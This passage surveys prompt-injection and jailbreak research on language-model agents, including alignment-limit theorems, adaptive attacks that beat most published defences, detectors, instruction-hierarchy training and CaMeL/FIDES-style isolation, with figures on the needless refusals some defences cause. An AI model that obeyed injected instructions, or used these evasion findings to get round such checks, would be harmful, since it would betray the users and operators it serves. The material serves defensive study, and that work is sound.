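These mechanisms explain why particular attacks work, but not whether some attack exists for every output. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, approach that problem mathematically. They score every sentence from −1 to +1 on some behaviour, such as politeness, and judge a model by the average score of the sentences it writes. Then they describe the model's probabilities *P* as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

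$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Alignment training makes α, the weight of the bad component, very small. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero.
- The bad component's average score is no higher than some negative number γ.
- The components are distinguishable. In text drawn from the bad component, each new sentence is on average more probable under that component than under the good one, by a margin of more than β in the logarithm of the probability.

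Under these assumptions, for any ε above zero, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The right prompt can thus make the model behave almost as badly as its bad component.

A simplified version of the argument treats the prompt as evidence about which component is writing. Each sentence typical of the bad component multiplies the odds in its favour by about $e^{\beta}$, so after *n* sentences

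$$\frac{\text{weight of the bad component}}{\text{weight of the good component}} \approx \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,e^{n\beta}$$

Suppose α is one in a million and β is 1. After 14 sentences the two components have roughly equal weight, and after 20 the bad component has 99.8% of the weight. If better training made α a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only seven more sentences. If β were 0.01, the same reduction in α would require about 700 more sentences. Wolf and colleagues report preliminary signs that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes bad behaviour easier to distinguish, which would increase β and so help the attacker.

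Any model can be written as a mixture of this kind, so the most questionable assumption is that its components are distinguishable. A well-trained model might have learned from many conversations in which a user writes something vile and the assistant politely declines. Vile text from a user would then fit the good component quite well and do little to shift the odds away from it.

In an experiment closer to an attacker's practical problem, Geiping and colleagues repeated the numbers test with attacks and targets of various lengths. Longer targets generally needed longer attacks. They suggest that the two lengths grow in proportion, in line with the theorem, but say the attack may have to grow faster than the target. If so, the context window would limit how much text an attacker could force. The connection with the theorem is loose, because the theorem concerns average behaviour while the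 numbers test demands an exact string.

The measured lengths also depend heavily on the search. There are $10^{15}$ possible strings of 15 digits, but three of Llama 2's ASCII tokens can form only about $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ texts. An attacker would need at least four tokens to have a different text for every string, while the best-known example used 256. A better search might close part of that gap, and Geiping and colleagues say the experiment would be worth repeating with other methods.

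A target's length is a rough measure of how hard it is to make a model produce it. The repeated greeting behind the endless replies is longer than 15 digits but much more predictable, because after a few repetitions a language model assigns a high probability to another one.

Neither result shows that an attacker can force a particular output from a deployed model. The theorem proves that a prompt exists, but not that anyone can find or send it, and it doesn't account for the filters and other software around the model. The measurements come from a small open model whose gradients the researchers could use. The shop's assessor can't conclude from the theorem that some email will trigger a false refund. He would learn more from measurements of how many attempts a black-box attacker needs to force longer and less likely outputs from the model the shop uses.

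## Retraining the model and filtering its text

A developer who understands why a model follows hostile text can try to remove the weakness by retraining the model. An operator who only rents the model can't retrain it, but can change the prompt around the hostile text or run other programs that check the model's input and output. The online shop rents its model, so it depends on its supplier for retraining.

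### Training a model to rank its instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares an application built on a language model to a computer that gives every program full control. Operating systems solved that problem with levels of privilege. The paper proposes similar levels for instructions, with models trained to follow the more privileged one when two conflict. OpenAI has since added a level between the system and the user for developers who build products on the model, and tool output still ranks last.

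Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define this ranking precisely. Let $\mathcal{B}_0$ be the set of all possible replies, and let $\mathcal{C}_i$ be the replies that satisfy the instructions at level *i*, counting down from the top. Then

$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if the two sets overlap} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

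and the model may give any reply in the last set. Suppose the shop's system prompt forbids refunds until a parcel has come back. A customer who still has the parcel writes in and asks for an answer in French, and a review orders an immediate refund. Many permitted replies are in French, so the model follows that request. No permitted reply includes the refund, so it ignores the review.

Taken literally, the rule only settles conflicts between instructions. If a review contained an instruction to recommend a rival shop, and no higher-priority instruction forbade it, the model should comply. To prevent this, the shop would have to state in its system prompt that the model should not follow instructions in reviews.

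Guo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, trained GPT-5 Mini on the ranking with reinforcement learning. Each exercise has a rule in a high-ranking message, such as a PIN the model must not reveal, and a short program that checks whether a reply keeps the rule. The training goes like this:

1. An attacking model without safety training writes a lower-ranking message meant to make the model break the rule. It tries the message on the current version of the model and revises it, within a fixed budget.
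2. The model answers the finished message several times.
3. The checking program scores the answers, and training makes the passing ones more likely.

The tasks are easy apart from the conflict between instructions, so a model that fails has usually ranked the instructions wrongly. A program scores the answers, so the model can't earn a reward by fooling a judge. It could still do well by refusing everything that mentions a password, so some exercises punish refusals. In these, the password isn't secret, but the request for it looks suspicious.

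Across 16 tests, average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The score rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal prompt injections, but from 88% to 91% on the public test CyberSecEval 2. Science and mathematics scores stayed about the same, but the model became slightly less pleasant to use, with its score for users' preferences falling from 0.46 to 0.40. Leaving out the exercises that penalize refusals would have raised robustness to 95.7%, but reduced the helpfulness score from 0.773 to 0.613.

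OpenAI also paid 127 people to attack the models, with bonuses for success. In each assignment, one person tried to make one model break one type of rule, and could keep revising the attack.

| Model | Assignments that succeeded | Attempts that succeeded | Average attempts per assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.2% | 1.5% | 33 |
| After training | 11.7% | 0.4% | 52 |
| After training, with a second model checking replies | 7.1% | 0.2% | 43 |

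Most combinations of model and rule faced 17 attackers. If each attacker had an independent 11.7% chance of breaking the rule, at least one would succeed about 88% of the time, though the true figure is probably lower because some types of rule must have been harder to break than others. Training that stops most individual attackers may therefore still fail when many people try. The rules also came from the same 19 types that the model had practised, and OpenAI ran the tests itself, so the improvement could be smaller for an agent that handles refunds.

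The ranking also depends on the software around the model to label text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training gives text in a privileged position more influence, which makes a labelling mistake a security problem. If the shop's software copied reviews into the system prompt, a model trained to follow the ranking would be more likely to obey them than one without that training.

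### A separate channel for data

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that try to separate instructions from data, much as parameterised queries do to prevent SQL injection. StruQ uses reserved delimiters to split the prompt into an instruction field and a data field, and trains the model to follow only the instruction field. SecAlign adds training on pairs of answers to the same prompt, teaching the model to prefer the answer that does the user's task over the one that obeys an injection. Meta SecAlign applies this method to a large model, and its developers reported that only 2% of a standard set of attacks on agents succeeded.

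The separation is weaker than in a database, because both fields still reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Ye and colleagues' probes showed how readily a model can take text for something other than what its tags indicate. Developers have therefore tried to put the label on every token. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) describes one method that gives each privilege level its own trained list of numbers, $s$, and adds it to the token's embedding, $e$:

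$$e'_i = e(x_i) + s(\ell_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the token and $\ell_i$ its level. The paper's own method also adds the signal to the model's later calculations. An attacker can imitate a delimiter but can't change which numbers the software adds to his text. The model still has to learn to act on those numbers.

These methods require retraining the model, and the application has to sort its text correctly. They suit the shop's reviews, which are plainly data, but don't help much with the emails, because a customer's email is the request the assistant has to act on.

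### Training on attacks

OpenAI's training loop is a form of adversarial training, in which a developer searches for attacks on the current model and trains the model to withstand them. If θ stands for the model's weights, *x* for the attack text, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}$ for a loss that is high when the attack works, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_x \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta, x)\right]$$

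Finding the inner maximum, the strongest attack on the current model, takes a lot of computation. Even the shortest GCG runs by Geiping and colleagues examined 256,000 candidate texts, and a developer would need new runs throughout training as the model changed. Developers instead use a search that takes less computation, such as an attacking model with a limited number of tries, so the model may never be trained on the strongest attacks.

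Training on a fixed collection of known attacks takes even less compute. *The Attacker Moves Second* compares this with earlier work on image classifiers, where such training quickly failed against new attacks. Searching for attacks throughout training made those classifiers meaningfully more robust, but only against the kinds of attack the search covered.

Three of the researchers behind GCG helped introduce circuit breakers in 2024. In this method, the developer trains the model so that its activations on harmful text point in a new direction, while those on ordinary text stay much the same. If an attack gets the model to start a forbidden answer, the altered activations should make it produce nonsense, whatever form the attack took. The training requires examples of harmful text, so the method suits jailbreaks better than injections. An injection can cause harm through text that looks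 harmless, such as an instruction to issue a £200 refund that the customer isn't owed.

### Changing the prompt

An operator can add a prompt defence without access to the model's weights. One approach is to mark untrusted text, such as a web page, by putting delimiters around it, inserting special characters throughout it, or encoding it in Base64. In the system prompt, the operator tells the model to treat marked text as information only. The best-known version of this approach is called Spotlighting. Another approach, called sandwiching, repeats the user's task after the untrusted text, so that the last instruction in the prompt is the user's.

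Robust prompt optimisation (RPO) uses gradient-based search, as GCG does, but for defence rather than attack. It searches for text that an operator can add to the prompt to make the model refuse known jailbreaks.

*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) also mentions paraphrasing the input, which could break up text that depends on exact tokens. The paper notes that a general weakness of changing the prompt is that the hostile instruction usually remains in the context window, where the model can obey it.

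Prompt defences add a few tokens and sometimes make the model perform worse. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Llama 3.3 70B completed 57% of ordinary agent tasks without marking and 39% with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's completion rate barely changed.

### Filtering text that looks strange

Optimised gibberish looks nothing like a customer's email, and a perplexity filter makes use of that difference. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For *n* tokens with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, it is

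$$\text{PPL} = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n\right)^{-1/n}$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. The table uses invented probabilities for three passages of five tokens each:

| Passage | Token probabilities | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about a late parcel | 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0.25 | 0.001 | 4 |
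| Optimised gibberish | 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.00001, 0.001 | 10⁻²⁰ | 10,000 |
| A polite request for a refund that nobody owes | 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.001 | 4 |

A filter with a limit of 1,000 would block the gibberish but let the other two requests through. It measures only how predictable the words are, and a dishonest request can be as predictable as an honest one.

Gibberish is also harder to detect in a long message. If 20 such tokens appear in an email of 500, the perplexity of the whole email rises only from 4 to about 5.4, so the filter has to score short stretches separately. This increases the risk of false alarms, since a short stretch might be a product code or an address in a language the scoring model handles poorly. An attacker with access to gradients can add perplexity to the loss and search for text that is both effective and predictable, though this makes the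 search harder.

Random perturbation exploits the fragility of optimised text. The operator makes several copies of a message, changes some characters at random in each, runs the model on all of them, and accepts the majority's result. Suppose an attack fails if any of 20 critical characters changes, and the software changes each character with a probability of 10%. The attack survives in one copy with a probability of

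$$0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$$

and in at least three copies out of five about 1.5% of the time. An instruction in ordinary sentences is likely to survive, because models can read text with spelling mistakes. Five copies cost about five times as much to process. At the shop they would also cause chaos, since an eight-digit order number would come through unchanged in only 43% of the copies.

### Detectors and classifiers

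An injection detector reads outside text before the main model does, and the software blocks whatever the detector flags. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small language models fine-tuned to separate attacks from harmless text. Google sells a service called Model Armor for the same purpose. Detectors are easy to add to an existing system, but Zhong and colleagues argue that they depend on patterns from known attacks, such as the word "ignore". They can flag innocent uses of such a word and miss attacks that avoid it.

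Blocking has a drawback even when the alarm is correct. If the shop's software discards every page on which it finds an injection, a hostile reviewer can stop the assistant from answering questions about a product. To avoid this, Zhong and colleagues built Rennervate, which tries to remove only the injected words. It uses the model's attention to score each token of the outside text, averages the score with those of neighbouring tokens, and deletes the tokens that seem to belong to an injection. A long run of such tokens also triggers an alert. The researchers report that, in their own tests, it beat 15 other defences and withstood attackers who knew how it worked. Rennervate needs access to the model's internals, which the shop doesn't have.

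Other detectors use a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel tells a separate model to repeat a secret word and ignore the outside text. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the text has probably hijacked it. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from the outside text. The second run adds computation to every task.

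Classifiers can also check what the model writes. An output classifier examines the result directly, which is an advantage however the attacker disguised the request. For an agent, the classifier has to check tool calls as well as text, and it needs enough context to show what the user wanted.

Some companies run classifiers by default on the models they sell. Dziemian and colleagues asked them to switch these off for Gray Swan's contest, so attackers might have done worse against the full products. But the extra layer isn't always worthwhile. When Guo and colleagues tried several simple additions on standard tests, some made the original GPT-5 Mini more robust while slightly reducing its capability. The specially trained version became only a little more robust and lost more capability, and a few additions even made it less robust.

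### Ordinary requests that get blocked

A filter that sounds accurate can still block a great many honest people. If it wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests and a service receives a million of them, it blocks 10,000. Suppose the same service also receives 100 attacks and the filter catches 90. The share of alarms that are real attacks is then

$$\frac{90}{10{,}000 + 90} \approx 0.9\%$$

so the staff would have to look at about 111 innocent requests for every attack they found. A small shop with 300 emails a day would have about three false alarms, which someone could easily read. Agents have a further problem, because one task may involve many checks. If an agent reads 20 documents and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the filter will interrupt 18% of its tasks.

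Some filters do much worse than 1%. Li, Yu and colleagues gave five of them harmless prompts, then another 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. They also tried the second set with those words removed. The table shows how often each filter raised a false alarm:

| Filter | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with attack words | Same prompts, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
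| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Protect AI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues emphasise the increase of 40 to 50 percentage points for Protect AI and Lakera between the first two columns, but those columns contain different prompts. Comparing the last two columns is fairer. There, the words account for 30 points with Protect AI and only 11 with Lakera, so something else about the prompts must have set off Lakera's filter.

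Attack words had a smaller effect on models trained with StruQ or SecAlign, raising refusals by at most 12 points above those of the untrained model. Position mattered far more. The researchers put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt and checked the answers separately. These are the results for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge:

| Model | Training | Refused: first question | Refused: second question | Correct: first question | Correct: second question |
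|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 55.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% | 45.5% | 48.6% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 29.9% | 19.1% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 30.8% | 3.8% |

In the attacks used for training, the injected instruction usually comes after the genuine one. A model can do well on these examples by ignoring later instructions, without learning to recognise an attack. When a prompt contained five questions, a Mistral model trained with StruQ answered each question less often the later it appeared. A customer who asks about his parcel and then about the returns policy could likewise get no answer to the second question.

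This training is partly meant to make models ignore a second task, since an injection is also a second task. But the trained models also answered fewer first questions correctly, which that purpose doesn't justify.

The damage doesn't seem inevitable. Li and colleagues suggest adding harmless examples that look like attacks, much as OpenAI did with its exercises against needless refusals. On a separate test of such refusals, OpenAI's model scored 91% before training and 90% after. The large Meta SecAlign model completed 73% of ordinary agent tasks, compared with 57% for the Llama model it came from. An operator can't assume either result for a new product, so the shop should test any model or filter on its own customers' emails before adopting it.

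### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tests 12 defences. Developers had originally reported attack success rates close to zero for most of them, but had generally tested their defences with old attacks from fixed collections, or with standard search programs that took no account of the defence. An adaptive attacker knows or learns how the defence behaves and changes the attack to suit.

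The researchers used four kinds of attacker, choosing for each defence the methods that seemed most likely to work. They tried GCG only against RPO. A language model trained by reinforcement learning had 32 sessions of five attempts for each case. A search program had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite promising earlier attempts, and could query the target up to 800 times. The human attackers were more than 500 people who took part in a contest.

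The table gives the best automated result for each defence. The fixed attack is a standard AgentDojo attack, and the last column shows the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the agent completed. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except with Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model. A dash means the researchers tested the defence on other kinds of task.

| Where it acts | Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
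|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Prompt | Marking (Spotlighting) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt | Repeating the user's task | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Prompt | RPO | – | 98% | – |
| Training | Circuit breakers | – | 100% | – |
| Training | StruQ | – | 100% | – |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 73% |
| Filter | Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
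| Filter | Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Secret check | MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel | – | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task | – |

Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks was largest when the researchers added marking to Meta SecAlign, where the fixed attack succeeded 1% of the time and the adaptive one 99%. Repeating the user's task on the same model gave rates of 4% and 99%. A developer who tested only the fixed attack would have concluded that either defence stopped nearly all attacks.

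The table also shows that the filters PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the old attack's success rate. PIGuard stopped the attack completely but nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent could finish.

GPT-5 Mini resisted the attacks better than the other models. The fixed attack never worked on it, and the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time without a defence, 69% with the user's task repeated, and 47% with marking. The researchers expect that a larger budget would raise these figures, but they didn't test this.

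As a group, people did better than the search program. In each of the 29 situations that both attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. The contestants didn't know which defences were in place. But this compares a crowd with a single run of a program, and the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75% of them, only slightly more than the program.

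The study doesn't cover perplexity filters or random perturbation. It also leaves out agents that fix their plan before reading any outside text, because attacks on them would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen cases. Apart from these gaps, it is strong evidence against trusting a defence that has been tested only against fixed attacks. Claudini's gradient search later broke Meta-SecAlign-70B in a different way, so this conclusion doesn't depend on one method of attack.

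### The case for imperfect defences

Defenders can reply that a defence doesn't have to stop every attacker. If it makes an attack difficult enough, most people will give up or choose an easier target. On that view, a study that gives attackers almost unlimited computing power doesn't measure whether a defence would deter most people. The search program also received the filters' confidence scores, which a real attacker would rarely see.

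There is some evidence that defences make attacks harder. When it succeeded, the search typically needed 14 queries against Llama 3.3 70B and 37 against Meta SecAlign. Against GPT-5 Mini, it needed 58 queries without a defence and 110 with MELON. In the human contest, MELON cut the success rate of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning from 11.1% to 0.4%. However, an attacker can easily make 110 queries, and other defences didn't even have this effect. Submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with marking (43.7%) than without it (28.8%). Each of these human comparisons uses a single task, so they can't show how a defence performs in general.

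Several layers should work better than one, especially if they fail independently. If a model obeys 5% of attacks and a filter misses 20%, independent failures would let only 1% past both. More get past when an attacker searches for text that beats both at once. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that combining filters didn't stop its attacks. Guo and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they trained an attacking model against their improved GPT-5 Mini. The attacker's success rate kept climbing, but much more slowly when a second model checked the replies.

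The best evidence for retraining is that newer models resist old attacks much better. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), attacks reused from Gray Swan's contest now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tests instructions hidden in documents that a model uses to prepare compliance paperwork. These attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% on the older GPT-4o, and between 84% and 90% on three small open models. The models differ in size and age as well as training, so security training can't explain the whole gap. On Claude Sonnet 5, several kinds of attack succeeded at most 5% of the time, so others must have succeeded more often than the 10.7% average.

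Outside tests don't always show such low rates. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents, a judging model classified 19.6% of attacks across all the tested models as successful. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 3.2%, but the researchers warn against treating this as evidence of robustness, because a spending limit cut its runs short.

Developers' familiarity with Gray Swan's attacks may explain part of the improvement. Gray Swan has tried to keep up by repeating its contest, running six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports that stronger automated attackers still succeed against the most robust models. Models have improved, but mainly against attackers who don't adapt.

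Whether that is enough depends on how much an attacker gains from a success. OpenAI measured a 0.2% success rate per attempt for its best combination, so an attacker would need about 500 attempts on average. Few people would try that many times to make a chatbot swear. But a program can send 500 emails for almost nothing, and a single success at the shop gives the attacker £200 and a text he can try again.

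## Limiting what a coerced model can do

Geiping and colleagues concluded that any output influenced by user text is insecure. Even if they are right, a designer can still build a useful system by having the software around the model limit what it does with the output. Those limits must hold even if an attacker wrote every word of the output.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can meet this standard, so all their designs give up some generality.

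### Fewer powers

The simplest limit is least privilege, which means giving a program only the powers its job requires. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang put it first among their defences for agents. The online shop's assistant can pay up to £200 to any bank account, but it only needs to refund a customer's own order.

An agent with many jobs can have different tools for each. Costa, Köpf and colleagues tested this in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), using AgentDojo, whose tasks involve office work, travel, banking and Slack messages. When a basic agent had all its tools, 152 injections succeeded. That number fell to 20 when the model first discarded the tools that the user's task didn't need. The remaining tools can still do damage. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can only find and move files, which an attacker could use to copy sensitive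 documents to a public drive.

An attacker needs three things to steal data: private data, text he controls, and a way to send information out. A designer can prevent the theft by removing one of them. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used proof-checking software to establish when this works. In one example, Alice's agent looks up her account number and then summarises an email. The email tells the agent to fetch a web address with the account number at the end, which would send the number to the attacker's server. The theft fails if the agent has lost access to the web tool by the time it reads the email. Waiting to withdraw the tool until just before the agent looks up a secret can be too late, because the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session.

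The proof covers any instruction an attacker might plant, provided that each one triggers a single tool call and that the model doesn't look at the secret to decide when to obey. It deals only with leaks, so it doesn't cover an injection that makes an agent pay a false refund without revealing anything.

Links need similar restrictions. Some chat programs load images automatically, so an image address containing a customer's details can send those details to an attacker without the user clicking anything. An email can also carry data in invisible characters. The application can block outside images, allow only links on a fixed list, and strip invisible characters before it sends anything.

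### Six patterns for agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to stop untrusted text from controlling an agent:

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice, if he writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | Change what goes into an action, such as the body of an email |
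| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get his own document misclassified |
| Dual model | A planner with tools never sees outside text, and a reader without tools does | Falsify the reader's answer |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a whole program, which may call readers | Falsify the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the removal |

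The car dealer's chatbot could have used context minimisation. The model would turn the customer's message into a database search for current offers, and the software would then delete the message from the context window. Any plea for a huge discount would be gone by the time the model wrote its reply.

### CaMeL and plans written in code

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, implements the code-then-execute pattern. Its planner receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools and environment, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A reader model without tools extracts the information the program needs from untrusted text. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

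Suppose a manager asks such an agent to send the latest supplier invoice to Priya in accounts. The planner might write:

```
files = search_files("supplier invoice")
latest = reader("Which of these is the most recent?", files)
send_email(to="priya@shop.example", attachment=latest)
```

An instruction hidden in one of the files can't add a fourth line, because the planner never sees the files. It could make the reader choose the wrong file, but that file would still go to Priya.

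The danger is greater if the manager asks the agent to use an address from the supplier's last message, because the program then takes the recipient from untrusted text. An attacker could substitute their own address without changing the plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that checks the tags and allows or denies the call. A policy could block the agent from sending an invoice to an address that came from an email.

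*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "control-flow integrity" for the protection of the plan. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches the agent follows, but can't create a new one. The guarantee holds only if the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy.

In a small test of the same idea, *The Framing Gap* (2026) split an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B into a planner and a reader. None of 210 attempts to steal a secret succeeded, because the reader never had access to the secret. The agent still produced satisfactory summaries in nine of ten ordinary runs. The task was an easy case, since the plan didn't depend on what the page said.

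Attackers can also falsify data without planting instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that, on AgentDojo, such attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence and 25.0% against CaMeL without policies, often by making the reader extract the wrong value. Ordinary policies lowered the rate only to 23.1%. A strict mode stopped every attack by also tracking indirect influence. For example, if a program pays a bill only when the reader marks it as overdue, an email can determine whether the payment happens even if the amount and account come from trusted records. According to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real systems.

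The guarantee can also fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction, which the first two agents handled safely as data. But the coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

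Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents separately. On a benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected individually, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. An attack designed for the weakness in individual protection still succeeded, so a low attack success rate on a benchmark can miss this kind of flaw.

### Tracking where information came from

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets its planner change course as it works. It attaches two labels to each piece of data, one for whether the source is trusted and one for who may read it. When the agent combines *x* and *y*, the result carries the stricter of each label:

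$$\text{trusted}(x,y) = \text{trusted}(x) \wedge \text{trusted}(y) \qquad \text{readers}(x,y) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. If either document comes from an untrusted source, the summary is also treated as untrusted.

Two rules then govern the tools. The agent may take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision, and may send data only to people allowed to read it. Some tools must satisfy both rules, and others only one.

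A single untrusted email in the context window would quickly block most actions, so FIDES stores such text in variables and shows the planner only their names. Suppose the user asks it to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one:

1. The software fetches the emails and puts their text in a variable.
2. The planner asks an isolated model whether the variable contains a meeting request, and the software restricts the answer to yes or no.
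3. The planner reads the answer. If it is yes, the planner asks the isolated model to extract the date, time and participants into a second variable.
4. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

An attacker can invent a meeting in an email, but a yes-or-no answer can't carry other instructions to the planner. The designer still has to decide whether the answer is safe enough to act on, since it is based on an untrusted email.

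With its rules in force, FIDES stopped every real injection in the AgentDojo test. The researchers had labelled a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company using FIDES has no list of future attacks to work from, and if it wrongly labels a field as trusted, FIDES's guarantee doesn't cover text planted there.

FIDES also allows some indirect leaks. Someone who can see which tools an agent uses, and in what order, may be able to infer something about the private data behind its choices. The researchers believe that blocking these leaks would rule out too much useful work.

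Another gap is that FIDES discards its labels at the end of each run, according to *MemLineage* (2026). If an agent saves a note from a hostile email and reads it the next day, the software needs some other record that the note is untrusted. *SPA* (2026) extends this kind of tracking to agents that carry information from one request to the next.

### How much useful work is lost

The obvious objection is that people want agents precisely because they can read something unexpected and decide what to do. The table shows the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Costa and colleagues' agents completed with GPT-4o, without any attack:

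| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The researchers emphasise that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but both agents in that comparison had the checks. FIDES's completion rate was about 34 percentage points lower than that of the basic agent without checks, on average over the four settings.

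Some of these failures were by design. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is the same behavior an injection exploits. In the banking and Slack tests, more than 40% of tasks required the agent to choose its actions from data it had read, compared with 5% of the office tasks. Other failures happened because GPT-4o mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's score on the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise found that multi-CaMeL tended to reduce task performance less as models improved.

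Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the usual comparison is unfair. It puts a protected agent working alone against an unprotected one that, in practice, would need a person to approve its important actions. They therefore counted the tasks each agent could finish without approval, and the approvals needed for the tasks it completed. These are the results with the model o3-mini:

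| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Approvals across completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, asking before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic with labels and rules | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | About 17 |

PRUDENTIA, the researchers' own version of FIDES, gives the planner the rules so that it can try to avoid breaking them. With another model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

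The protection may have no drawbacks when a task doesn't depend on untrusted text. In a browser test, attackers diverted an unprotected agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. PRUDENTIA resisted every attack, needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected agent. But the only tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, so it never had to read untrusted text to decide what to do.

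These results support the objection for an assistant that has to follow whatever instructions it finds in a file, but not for a service with a few predictable jobs, such as the shop's.

### Approval by a person

Requiring a person to approve actions could let an agent do more without giving it complete freedom. The usual objection is that people stop reading the requests. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier research on this confirmation fatigue, but in their own experiments they assumed that the person would stop every attack. They measured how much the number of requests fell with better planning, but not whether people then read the requests more carefully.

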